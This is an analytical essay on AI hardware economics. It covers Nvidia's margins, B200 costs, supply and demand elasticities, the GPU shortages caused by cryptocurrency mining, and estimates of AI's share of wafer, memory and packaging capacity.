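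Moore's 1965 cost forecast relied on the same effect, but today a faster processor usually needs more memory. The H100 had 80 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. At the same $15 per gigabyte, the B300's memory would cost about $4,300. Memory prices also affect a chip's cost more than wafer prices do. If the price of HBM doubled, a B200 would cost about $3,700 more to make, and memory prices rose sharply in 2026.

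### How far the price could fall without better chips

Gross margin is the part of the price that remains after production cost:

gross margin = (price − production cost) ÷ price

On a B200 it is 79% at a price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. The H100's was higher still, above 85% according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*. If the margin shrank and production cost stayed at $6,400, a B200 that sells for $35,000 today would cost this much:

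| Gross margin on the chip | Price | Gain in speed per dollar | Years of Moore's law with the same effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% (now) | $35,000 | none | 0 |
| 70% | $21,300 | 1.6-fold | 1.4 |
| 50% | $12,800 | 2.7-fold | 2.9 |
| 27% | $8,800 | 4-fold | 4 |
| 0% | $6,400 | 5.5-fold | 4.9 |

The price could therefore fall by up to 82% without any technical progress. A drop that large would equal almost five years of Moore's law, but it could happen only once.

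Nvidia couldn't sell at production cost for long, because the $6,400 leaves out research and development. Huang said Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU designs. Spread over five million GPUs, that adds $2,000 each, which raises the price floor to about $8,400 and lowers the largest possible gain to 4.2-fold. More sales would reduce the amount added per GPU. Gains of roughly this size seem plausible, because in Epoch's quarterly series, the in-house chips that Google and Amazon get at close to cost offer 2.5 to 3.3 times the performance per dollar of a GB200. Part of that advantage could come from the chips' designs, though.

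Margins show little sign of collapsing so far. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is lower than the margin on a B200 alone, probably because Nvidia sells most of its GPUs inside servers and racks, whose other parts have lower margins. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter.

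A chipmaker's margin can fall without its prices falling. If memory becomes more expensive and Nvidia keeps its prices the same, chip area per dollar of production cost falls, and production cost rises as a share of the price. These changes cancel out, so the buyer gets the same chip area per dollar as before.

The cost of producing a chip also includes suppliers' profits. McKinsey's *Silicon squeeze* finds that the most profitable 5% of chip companies, led by Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and ASML, made $121 billion in profit in 2023 after subtracting the cost of capital. Competition could therefore reduce Nvidia's margin while suppliers raise their prices and take some of the difference. Nvidia has also committed to $390 billion of future supplies, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Those contracts could make it harder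 for Nvidia to cut costs quickly if AI demand weakened.

### A forecast built from these factors

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the computing speed of the largest AI training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, while speed per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold. He checks the second figure against the cost of complete systems. An H100, including its share of the data centre, cost about $45,000 and did 10^15 operations a second. A chip in a GB200 rack cost about $55,000 on the same basis and did 2.5 × 10^15, so speed per dollar doubled in roughly two years. If budgets stopped growing and only this trend continued, the 2,000-fold growth in computing speed that Nesov expects between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

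In the comments, a reader tried to derive the 1.4 figure from its components. The reader estimated that, for a fixed number format, speed per area has been growing 1.35-fold a year, with density contributing a factor of 1.25 and Nvidia's designs a factor of 1.1. Because density gains are slowing, the reader expected speed per area to grow 1.25-fold a year on average until 2045, if nobody builds artificial general intelligence before then.

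The rest had to come from chip area per dollar of selling price, which depends on both production cost and margin. The reader assumed a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin declines, plus about 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing, and rounded the result to 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.1 gives 1.375, close to Nesov's 1.4.

The agreement depends heavily on the fourfold gain, which adds 7% a year when spread over twenty years. Without it, the reader's other figures imply that speed per dollar grows by 31% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Margins are also unlikely to fall that evenly. If the whole gain came within five years, speed per dollar would grow by 73% a year in that period and 31% a year afterwards, so the average rate wouldn't match the growth in any year.

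A fourfold price cut is also close to the most Nvidia could make. By the calculation above, it would bring the price of a B200 down to about $8,800, barely more than the combined cost of production and development. GPUs make up about half the cost of a large cluster, so a fourfold fall in their price would raise the whole cluster's computing per dollar only 1.6-fold.

Nesov made a similar point in reply. He put the full cost of an H100 in a large data centre at about $49,000 and assumed that 90% of the server's price was profit. Removing all that profit would cut the full cost by 62%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. He also doubted that die area would get cheaper, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. The evidence so far supports him on this, since wafer prices have risen and production cost per unit of die area hardly changed between the H100 and the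 B200.

But Nesov was wary of singling out the margin as a one-time gain. He argued that much of Moore's law may consist of such gains, and that people call them one-time only because they know about them. This is a reasonable warning against subtracting every known one-time gain from the trend. It doesn't justify the estimate of 1.1-fold, though, because the reader had already counted the margin gain, which can only be counted once.

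### Who pays for denser chips

Another objection in the same discussion is that the chip industry has increased density by spending more and more on research. If most of the growth in that spending now comes from sales of AI chips, that growth will stop when AI budgets stop growing, and hardware progress could then drop to almost nothing. Forecasters who hold budgets flat but assume speed per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year would be relying on research that nobody is paying for.

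"Almost nothing" is probably too strong, because flat budgets would still leave research spending at a record level, and density would keep improving unless each further gain cost much more than the last. Nesov added that advances in chipmaking take many years to arrive, so this decade's spending may still produce improvements in the 2030s. Even the reader who raised the objection acknowledged that mobile phone sales alone might fund enough research.

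Factory costs, like research costs, push chip prices up. The essayist Gwern points to "Moore's Second Law", the observation that chip factories become much more expensive with each generation, and suggests that this could become a major limit on Moore's law. TSMC is reportedly raising its wafer prices to pay for new factories. Buyers therefore get more speed per area but less area per dollar, so a forecaster who extrapolates density while holding wafer prices constant will be too optimistic.

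The objection also connects the two assumptions behind the usual price forecast. If AI accounts for a small share of spending on chips, other buyers can keep paying for denser transistors after AI budgets level off. But if its share is large, the trend toward denser transistors depends on AI demand, so forecasters can't project the two separately.

### The case against a single smooth trend

*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, says a major weakness of forecasting models like Cotra's is how briefly they treat some of their most important parameters. These models rest on computational and economic abstractions, and the essay recommends that forecasters work out what drives progress inside the semiconductor industry before deciding which numbers belong in the model. It doesn't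 offer a better growth rate.

It argues that specialisation slows growth because companies that build so much of their hardware for one purpose can't easily redeploy it or switch to a different approach. It suggests that one sign of this would be general progress in semiconductors doing little for AI hardware. The B200 partly fits. Cheaper wafers would directly lower the cost of its dies, which make up 14% of its production cost, but 78% goes on specialised memory, packaging and the parts lost in packaging. A denser node would still help by making the whole package faster, but only if memory kept up.

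The essay concedes that extrapolating broad trends is usually more reliable over medium and long periods than reasoning about each process in detail. Nesov defends the 1.4-fold trend on similar grounds, pointing out that Moore's law continued for decades even though people always found it hard to predict what would sustain it next.

That defence works best for forecasts that cover decades. Over two or three years, changes in the margin can easily outweigh the technical trend. If Nvidia's margin on a B200 fell from 82% to 77%, speed per dollar would rise by about 25%, as much as the LessWrong reader expects speed per area to improve in a year. A rise in the margin from 77% to 82% would cancel a year of that improvement.

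## Why a small share of demand would keep prices on trend

The second assumption rests on AI being a small share of chip demand. AI chips come off the same production lines as processors for phones and laptops, so if AI takes only a small part of what those lines produce, total demand rises only a little even when AI demand triples. At a slightly higher price, some other buyers will wait or manufacturers will find it worthwhile to run idle machines, so AI companies get their extra chips at nearly the old price.

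### The formula

Let s be AI's share of demand for some input, such as advanced wafers, and suppose AI demand grows g-fold while all other demand stays the same. At the old price, total demand rises by a fraction s(g − 1). If AI's share is 2% and its demand triples, total demand rises by 4%.

The price then has to rise until supply and demand match again. How far depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall. Together they have to absorb the extra demand, so for small changes:

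price rise ≈ s(g − 1) ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The table below applies this to a tripling of AI demand. The smallest share is a 2023 estimate of Nvidia's part of leading-edge wafer production. The other two are close to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025 but over 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging. The elasticities are illustrative. Because some of the changes are large, the table uses the constant-elasticity version of the formula, which multiplies the price by (1 + s(g − 1)) raised to the power of 1 ÷ the sum of the elasticities.

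| AI's share of the input | Rise in total demand at the old price | Price rise if elasticities sum to 2 | Sum of 1 | Sum of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 12% | 24% | 11% | 24% | 54% |
| 90% | 180% | 67% | 180% | 684% |

The elasticities hardly affect the result in the top row, which is a large part of the argument's appeal because nobody knows them well. In the bottom row, the result depends almost entirely on them. Other buyers there also have little of the input left to give up. If AI already uses 90% of an input and capacity is fixed, AI's use of it can grow by only 11% even if every other buyer leaves.

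Each of these increases is in the price of one input, and an AI chip contains several inputs. On a B200 that sells for $35,000, the processor dies account for about 3% of the price. If wafers became 24% more expensive and Nvidia passed on the extra cost, the chip would cost about $220 more, or 0.6%. A 180% rise in the price of HBM would add about $5,200, or 15%.

AI accounts for close to 100% of demand for finished AI chips such as Nvidia's B200, so the argument can't rely on a small share there. The price of these chips can stay on trend only if Nvidia can easily get more of every input and doesn't raise its margin. Even if AI is a small share of demand for one input, Nvidia may not be able to get more of the others easily.

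### Room for a hundredfold increase

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers. They wrote that its production could in theory grow about a hundredfold if manufacturers gave it the capacity then used for iPhones, laptops and other products.

The estimate of Nvidia's share of advanced wafer production starts with its data-centre revenue, about $16 billion a year in early 2023. At roughly $16,000 for an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, that is about a million GPUs. At 50 GPUs per wafer, Nvidia needed about 20,000 wafers a year. Total production combines a rumoured 150,000 5-nanometre wafers a month from TSMC with half of Samsung's reported 60,000 at 5 and 7 nanometres. That is about 2 million wafers a year, so Nvidia's share was 1%. The estimate then doubles the total, because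 Nvidia's 2023 revenue was expected to come from both 5- and 7-nanometre chips, and this halves the share to 0.5%.

TSMC made the A100 on its 7-nanometre node, so an estimate based on A100s divides wafers from one node by the output of another. Halving the estimate to allow for this, by doubling the pool of wafers, assumes that the older node had as much capacity as the newer one, and the paper gives no figure for this. The hundredfold increase also depends on the 1% share, since a share of 0.5% would leave room for a 200-fold increase.

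Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a mistake in their cross-check. They counted about 150 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in the world, each able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a year, and concluded that half of them could produce about 2 million wafers a year. Those inputs give about 4.5 million, which, if anything, makes Nvidia's share smaller. They called their estimate very rough and claimed only that it was probably within a factor of ten, and none of these problems shows that it was further off than that.

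The larger problem is using the estimate as a claim about price. Suppose Nvidia's demand really did grow a hundredfold from a 1% share. Total demand at the old price would almost double, and if the elasticities sum to 1, the price of wafers would almost double too. Nvidia would have outbid every other buyer, including those making the most profitable phones. The paper doesn't claim this would be cheap, and its estimates suggest it would be slow. According to the paper, an order for 100,000 GPUs would take months to years, because Nvidia would have to negotiate more capacity with TSMC. An order for 10 million would take three to five years, because someone would have to build new factories, either for the GPUs or for the chips they displaced.

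Each GPU also uses more of a wafer than it used to. On the B200 figures given earlier, a wafer yields about 38 working dies and each GPU needs two, so a wafer makes about 19 GPUs instead of 50. Nvidia's share would have grown more than 2.5-fold even if its GPU sales had stayed the same.

### How quickly the room runs out

A small share can disappear quickly if it grows exponentially. Let g now stand for AI's yearly growth relative to capacity. If AI demand grows 2.5-fold in a year and capacity grows by 25%, g is 2. After t years AI's share is s × g^t, and it reaches 100% after

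t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years.

| AI's share today | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 13.1 years | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 1% | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 12% | 5.2 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 90% | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |

It therefore makes little difference whether Nvidia's share in 2023 was 0.5% or 1%. If AI's share doubles every year, starting from the smaller figure delays the point at which AI fills all capacity by one year. The growth rate matters much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 50% a year, which they called a blistering rate. At that rate, AI would take eleven years to grow from 1% of a fixed capacity to all of it.

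AI's share has grown faster than that. Dean put it at no more than 3% of TSMC's two newest production lines in 2023, and Epoch's figure for advanced logic in 2025 is 12%. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that the share at least doubled each year. If it kept doubling yearly, AI would go from 12% to using all the capacity in about three years. On the N3 node, where SemiAnalysis puts AI's share at nearly 60% in 2026, that would take less than a year. Prices would also react well before AI used all the capacity, since it would already be using a quarter of it two years earlier.

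Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses similar reasoning about a share that can grow only until it hits a cap. The report estimates how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing rises about threefold a year. Once that share reaches its limit, growth has to come from better software, cheaper hardware and global spending on computing, which Davidson expects to double about every three years. In his simplest calculation, training computation adjusted for better software grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

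Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than human labour almost as soon as it could do a job, because renting enough A100s to match a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed already cost only about $10 an hour. But he added in a footnote that once AI was adding trillions of dollars to the economy, large demand for AI chips could push prices "back up somewhat". He hadn't analysed how large this effect would be and said it would depend on how quickly chip production could increase.

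In his model, rising demand makes computing cheaper. Investors spend more on hardware research once they recognise AI's potential, and each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of computing per dollar. That may well be right over decades, but research takes years to produce better chips, and the model leaves out the effect of shortages, which can raise prices within weeks.

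### What cryptocurrency miners did to graphics-card prices

The small-share argument assumes that AI and other buyers draw on the same pool of chips, that manufacturers can switch capacity between them, and that there is enough time to do so. The cryptocurrency booms of 2017–18 and 2020–22 are a good test of all three assumptions. Miners earn coins by running calculations, and graphics cards were well suited to the calculations for Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. When Ethereum's price rose, miners suddenly wanted the same cards as gamers and AI researchers.

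By the broadest count, cryptocurrency miners bought about 0.8% of graphics units in 2017. *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data* estimated that they bought just over three million graphics cards, for $776 million, while manufacturers shipped more than 363 million graphics units. With elasticities that sum to 1, the formula would predict a price rise of less than 1%.

Prices of popular cards doubled instead. Electronics360's *Cryptocurrency Boom is Driving GPU Prices Sky-high* (2018) found Nvidia's GTX 1070 selling for nearly $800 on 1 February 2018, against a suggested price of $380. A shortage in 2017 had already doubled the price of some cards, and for more than a month that summer buyers could hardly find a GTX 1070, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* (2018).

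The formula fails here because the 363 million figure includes the graphics circuits built into ordinary computer processors, which can't substitute for a graphics card. Dividing AI's wafers by all the wafers in the world would be the same mistake.

*Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* (Peddie) gives a better measure for the second boom. It compares the number of graphics cards sold per new PC with the normal trend and attributes the excess to miners, who rarely buy a PC for each card. By this method, miners and speculators bought about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or roughly 700,000 high-end and midrange cards. At the time, cards on eBay cost about twice the retail price.

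These figures give a rough estimate of the elasticities. If output was fixed, the price had to double for other buyers to buy a quarter fewer cards, so the elasticities would sum to about 0.4. The true value was probably higher, because the pandemic had also increased demand and Peddie warned that his method was less precise than in 2017. But if 0.4 applied to advanced wafers, tripling AI's demand from a 12% share would raise their price by about 70%.

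During one shortage, the price of a graphics card depended more on what it could earn from mining cryptocurrency than on what it cost to make. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that second-hand prices very closely tracked Ethereum's, and that Nvidia's RTX 3080, with a suggested price of $699, sold for up to $2,400. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* found the same link in daily price movements for the RTX 3080 and the cheaper RTX 3060 Ti.

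#### Why manufacturers didn't make more cards

Spare capacity in one part of the supply chain did little to relieve the shortage of graphics cards. In January 2018 AMD said it was increasing production and had enough silicon but not enough memory, so a forecast based only on its access to silicon would have missed the shortage. Smith (2018), in *AMD to Ramp up GPU Production, But RAM a Limiting Factor*, explains that memory makers had moved production from graphics memory to ordinary memory, and that servers and phones were competing for what remained. Smith argues that memory prices would keep graphics cards expensive even if the supply of GPUs were unlimited.

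Manufacturers also had reason not to increase production. A GPU order takes months to fill, and mining demand could vanish before the chips arrived. Smith recalls that AMD had increased production in an earlier boom, and that miners flooded the market with used cards when it ended. Nvidia and AMD also gained little from the higher prices during the 2021 shortage because, as Peddie points out, most of the extra money went to retailers and speculators.

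Shipments did respond, but not by much. Computer Graphics World's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018) reports that manufacturers shipped 9.7% more cards in the last quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. They shipped 4.6% fewer than in the previous quarter, which Jon Peddie Research attributes partly to miners having made cards too expensive for other buyers. The drop is weak evidence for that explanation, since shipments fall by 4.4% in an average fourth quarter.

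AI developers were among those who paid more. WRAL TechWire's *Why AI and cryptocurrency are making one type of computer chip scarce* (2018) describes an AI company whose GPUs arrived four weeks late and cost about 15% more than six months earlier. The company blamed cryptocurrency miners.

#### How long the shortages lasted

The first spike was short. A GTX 1070 Ti cost about $450 at launch, $900 in January 2018 and $500 by June, according to ProPakistani's *Crytocurrency's Demise Has Helped Lower Prices for GPUs* (2018). Supply alone doesn't explain the drop, because the mining boom was fading and miners could buy specialised machines instead of graphics cards.

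The second took longer to fade. The website 3DCenter tracked how far retail prices in Germany and Austria stood above the manufacturers' list prices:

| | Nvidia cards | AMD cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | 34% above list | 42% above |
| May 2021 | about three times list | more than twice list |
| Early 2022 | 41% above | 35% above |
| Later in 2022 | 19% above | 12% above |
| A later survey | 2% above | 5% below |

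The early 2022 figures are from TechSpot's *Graphics cards hit their lowest prices since start*, the next row is from TechSpot's *Graphics cards are now within 12% of MSRP*, and the last row is from Tom's Hardware's *AMD GPU Prices Dip 8% Below MSRPs in Latest European Survey*.

As far as anyone has measured, neither boom changed the long-run trend much. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which collected about 38,000 retail prices for 352 GPU models, attributes a rise in the price of computing in 2017 to miners. Yet the price of 32-bit computing fell by around 13% a year from 2011 to early 2020, the same rate as from 2011 to the end of 2016. A forecaster could therefore have ignored the first boom when estimating a ten-year trend, but would have needed to account for it when budgeting for 2018.

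Having a small share of demand doesn't guarantee that a buyer's shortage will end quickly either. Carmakers account for only about 10% of world chip demand and don't need the newest nodes. They cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and when car sales recovered they couldn't get their supply back. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite estimates that the shortage reduced carmakers' output by 11 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion in 2021. Even with that much money at stake, chipmakers needed more than three years to meet the demand, and in late 2022 some manufacturing tools still took 24 to 30 months to arrive.

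How much new demand raises prices depends heavily on idle capacity. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) studied the rental market vast.ai when miners of a new cryptocurrency, Pearl, began renting cheap GPUs. The share of those GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, while their median rent rose by 38%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which Pearl miners used less, rose by 15% over the same period, so the study attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that rents for both kinds of GPU would otherwise have risen equally.

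The study calls this near-unit elasticity, comparing a 37-point rise in utilisation with a 38% rise in rents. But a rise from 57% to 94% means 65% more GPUs were in use, so the elasticity of supply was about 1.6, or 2.4 if mining caused only the 23 points of the rent increase. That is several times the figure implied by the 2021 shortage, and the obvious reason is that 43% of the GPUs had been idle. At 94% utilisation, that spare capacity was almost gone. AI chip manufacturing had no comparable spare capacity by May 2026, when CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint and warned that new capacity would take years to build.

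## What share of chip production AI uses

The price formula above depends on s, AI's share of demand for an input. Published values of s range from less than 0.2% to more than 90%, and most of them can be right at once because they are shares of different totals.

The smallest estimate comes from Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, who put AI chips at under 0.2% of the wafers that factories started in 2024, but about 20% of the chip industry's revenue. He gives no source for either figure. Deloitte expects the revenue share to reach about half in 2026, according to its *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's 2025 revenue.

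Two other estimates cover individual inputs. Epoch AI estimated how much advanced logic, HBM and packaging the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. It has published two versions with slightly different results, and the table gives the fuller version in brackets. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) presents SemiAnalysis' model of demand for TSMC's N3 wafers.

| Total | AI's share | Year | What counts as AI | Source |
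| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wafers started | under 0.2% | 2024 | AI chips, not defined further | Creative Strategies |
| Chip industry revenue | about 20% | 2024 | AI chips, not defined further | Creative Strategies |
| Chip industry revenue | about 50% | 2026 (forecast) | Generative AI chips | Deloitte |
| TSMC's revenue | high teens | 2025 | AI accelerators | TSMC |
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | about 12% (10%) | 2025 | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Epoch AI |
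| TSMC's N3 wafers | just under 60% | 2026 (model) | Accelerators, the processors that host them, and networking chips | Chiam and colleagues |
| TSMC's N3 wafers | 86% | 2027 (projection) | As for 2026 | Chiam and colleagues |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% (87%) | 2025 | The same four designers' accelerators | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by value | over 90% (90%) | 2025 | The same four designers' accelerators | Epoch AI |

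For a price forecast, the total should include only capacity that could make the part being priced, so the first row is far too broad.

The HBM row is arguably too narrow. Memory makers produce HBM mainly for AI chips, so AI's share of it would be high even if HBM were a tiny sideline. But HBM competes for factory space with DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026, or nearly 80% of HBM demand. HBM must therefore be a little under 9% of all the memory that buyers want. Each bit of HBM also takes about three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM, which gives its share of DRAM wafers:

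3 × 8.75 ÷ (3 × 8.75 + 91.25) ≈ 22%

With the newer HBM4, the ratio could rise to nearly four, which would make the share 28%. AI's full share is higher because AI servers need ordinary memory too. Nvidia's newest racks carry 1,536 GB of it for each Vera processor, three times as much as the previous generation. These shares are much smaller than 90%, but other buyers are still paying more. Deloitte reports that consumer memory prices roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025, and attributes the increase to AI demand and to memory makers' caution about adding capacity.

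### Why so few wafers bring in so much revenue

If AI chips take 0.2% of wafers and bring in 20% of revenue, each AI wafer must earn far more than an ordinary one. With w for AI's share of wafers and r for its share of revenue, the ratio is

revenue per AI wafer ÷ revenue per other wafer = r(1 − w) ÷ (w(1 − r))

which comes to about 125.

A ratio that large is plausible. By Epoch AI's fuller estimate, the four designers used 7.1% of advanced logic wafers in 2024, or about 177,000. A fifth of that year's industry revenue of roughly $650 billion is $130 billion, or about $730,000 for each of those wafers. Calculating from the B200's price gives a similar figure. One wafer yields enough working dies for 19 GPUs, which sell for $665,000 at $35,000 each, before any losses in packaging. TSMC's average across all its products was $8,088 per wafer in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Next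 Platform's *How Long Before Half Of TSMC’s Sales Are Driven By AI?* (2025).

Little of that difference comes from the wafer. TSMC charges about $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, roughly twice its average wafer price. Most of the rest of the $665,000 is Nvidia's margin, and the remainder pays for memory, packaging and other parts. AI's share of industry revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity it uses. If Nvidia raised its prices by 10%, AI's revenue share would rise even if it used no more wafers. Deloitte's figures show a similar gap between revenue and volume across the whole industry, with revenue up 22% in 2025 and wafer shipments up only about 5%.

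We can also use the 177,000 wafers to roughly check Bajarin's unsourced figure. They would be less than 0.2% of the total if the world started at least 89 million 12-inch wafers a year, about six times TSMC's shipment rate in mid-2025. This count leaves out the wafers used for HBM, so AI's true share of all wafers is higher than its share through processors alone, though still very small.

Deloitte also gives a figure of 0.2% for AI's share of the number of chips sold, but this is an arithmetic mistake. Deloitte assumes that a leading AI chip maker has secured 800,000 wafers for 2026, with 20 chips per wafer, and scales this up to about 20 million AI chips for the whole market. The industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, so the share is 0.002%, a hundred times smaller than Deloitte's figure. The correction hardly affects estimates of AI's share of manufacturing capacity, because the average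 chip sells for 74 cents and uses a tiny piece of silicon.

TSMC's revenue is a better guide than industry revenue because it excludes Nvidia's margin, but the estimates still disagree. TSMC's own figure, a high-teens share of its $122 billion revenue, comes to $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chips needed $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging in 2025, or 12.5% of TSMC's revenue. Other customers' AI chips could explain the difference, or Epoch may be undercounting wafers or assuming prices that are too low. The Next Platform's estimate is too high. It put AI at $8.78 billion in the second quarter, or 29% of TSMC's sales, and four such quarters would total $35 billion, far more than TSMC's figure.

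### How Epoch AI counts wafers, memory and packaging

Chip companies don't publish how many wafers their AI products use. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much of each input the four designers' chips needed and divides that by its estimate of how much the world produced.

TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue from each node. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. If TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at the newest nodes, world supply that quarter was about 445,000 wafers.

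TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch uses analysts' estimates for the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025) and assumes steady growth between them. It estimates the size of the HBM market in dollars by dividing SK Hynix's or Micron's HBM revenue by that company's market share. Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, serve as a check on the total.

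To estimate demand, Epoch starts with the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers largely from company revenue and average prices. It then adds chips that used production capacity but don't appear in sales. For example, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including raw materials and half-finished chips. It had also written off $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States restricted their export. Epoch estimates that this write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

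Epoch then dates each chip's use of inputs to before the chip's sale, because TSMC finishes the processor wafer about ten weeks before the sale and packaging starts about eight weeks before.

The last step turns chips into wafers:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies on a wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

The table below applies this method to a million B200s, using the yields and prices given earlier and assuming that 90% of packages work:

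| Input | Amount for a million B200s | Share of the world's 2025 supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced logic | 58,000 wafers | 1.5% |
| HBM | $3.2 billion | 9% |
| CoWoS packaging | 72,000 wafers | 11% |

The same GPUs use a six or seven times larger share of the world's HBM and packaging than of its advanced logic. Phones and laptops need advanced logic too, so manufacturers were already making a lot of it before AI demand took off. They had little reason to make as much HBM or CoWoS packaging.

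Epoch samples each uncertain input many times from a range, as it did for the cost of a B200. It reports the median result and an interval that contains 90% of the results.

#### Twelve per cent or ten

The two versions of Epoch AI's estimate give similar figures for how many advanced wafers AI used. The first version puts the total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers and AI's share at 12%, which is 384,000 to 420,000 wafers, or about 400,000. The fuller version implies a supply of 3.8 million, and AI's 10% share of that is about 380,000.

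The two versions differ mainly in their figure for total wafer output. The first assumes that TSMC makes the processors 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so it compares chips from 2025 with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, when output was lower. The fuller version uses the ten-week lag and all of 2025. A forecaster can use either share, but the difference between them isn't evidence that AI's use fell.

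#### Checks against other estimates

The packaging and memory figures are close to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For HBM in 2025, TrendForce's shares for the four designers add up to 95%, compared with Epoch's 90%. Epoch's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, there are slightly fewer advanced wafers than Epoch estimates, so AI's share of them is slightly larger.

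Agreement between analysts is only partly reassuring, because manufacturers keep their yields secret and all the analysts have to estimate them. If 50% of processor dies worked instead of 60%, making the same number of GPUs would take a fifth more wafers. That alone would raise AI's share of advanced logic from 10% to 12%.

Epoch's count also leaves out a good deal of AI, so its 10% to 12% is best treated as a minimum for AI as a whole. It covers only four designers, which excludes Huawei and the smaller American projects, and it omits the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI servers need. It includes no inventories for Google or Amazon, which Epoch acknowledges probably makes their use look too low.

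The omission of Chinese companies matters most for HBM. The four designers' share rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, but AI as a whole was probably already using much more than 66% in 2024. In the last quarter of that year, buyers outside the four took more than a third of the market, worth about $2.65 billion. Epoch connects this to reports that Chinese companies, whose AI chips also need HBM, were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect. Part of the later increase in the four designers' share came from the controls shutting out Chinese buyers.

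The scarcest input also changed during 2025, which annual averages don't show. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose to 97% in the last quarter, as Nvidia moved from the H100, with 80 GB per chip, to the B300, with 288 GB. Epoch warns that the figure for that quarter depends heavily on how it dates Nvidia's inventory.

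### What changed in 2026

In Epoch's own series, AI's share of advanced logic rose from 7.1% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025. AI's wafer use more than doubled, from 177,000 to roughly 380,000, but total supply also grew by about half, so the share grew by about 40%. That is slower than the yearly doubling suggested by comparing Dean's 2023 figure with Epoch's for 2025. If AI's wafer use and total supply kept growing at the same rates, AI's share would take almost seven years to go from 10% to 100%.

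In 2025, Epoch AI judged that Apple alone probably used more wafers from the N3 node than all four AI designers together. For 2026, Chiam and colleagues put AI at just under 60% of N3 output, with most of the rest going to phones and PCs.

The jump is so large partly because several AI companies changed nodes at the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, whereas most AI chips sold in 2025 used versions of N5. SemiAnalysis also counts AI more broadly than Epoch does. Its 60% figure includes two other N3 products, Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect Nvidia's GPUs.

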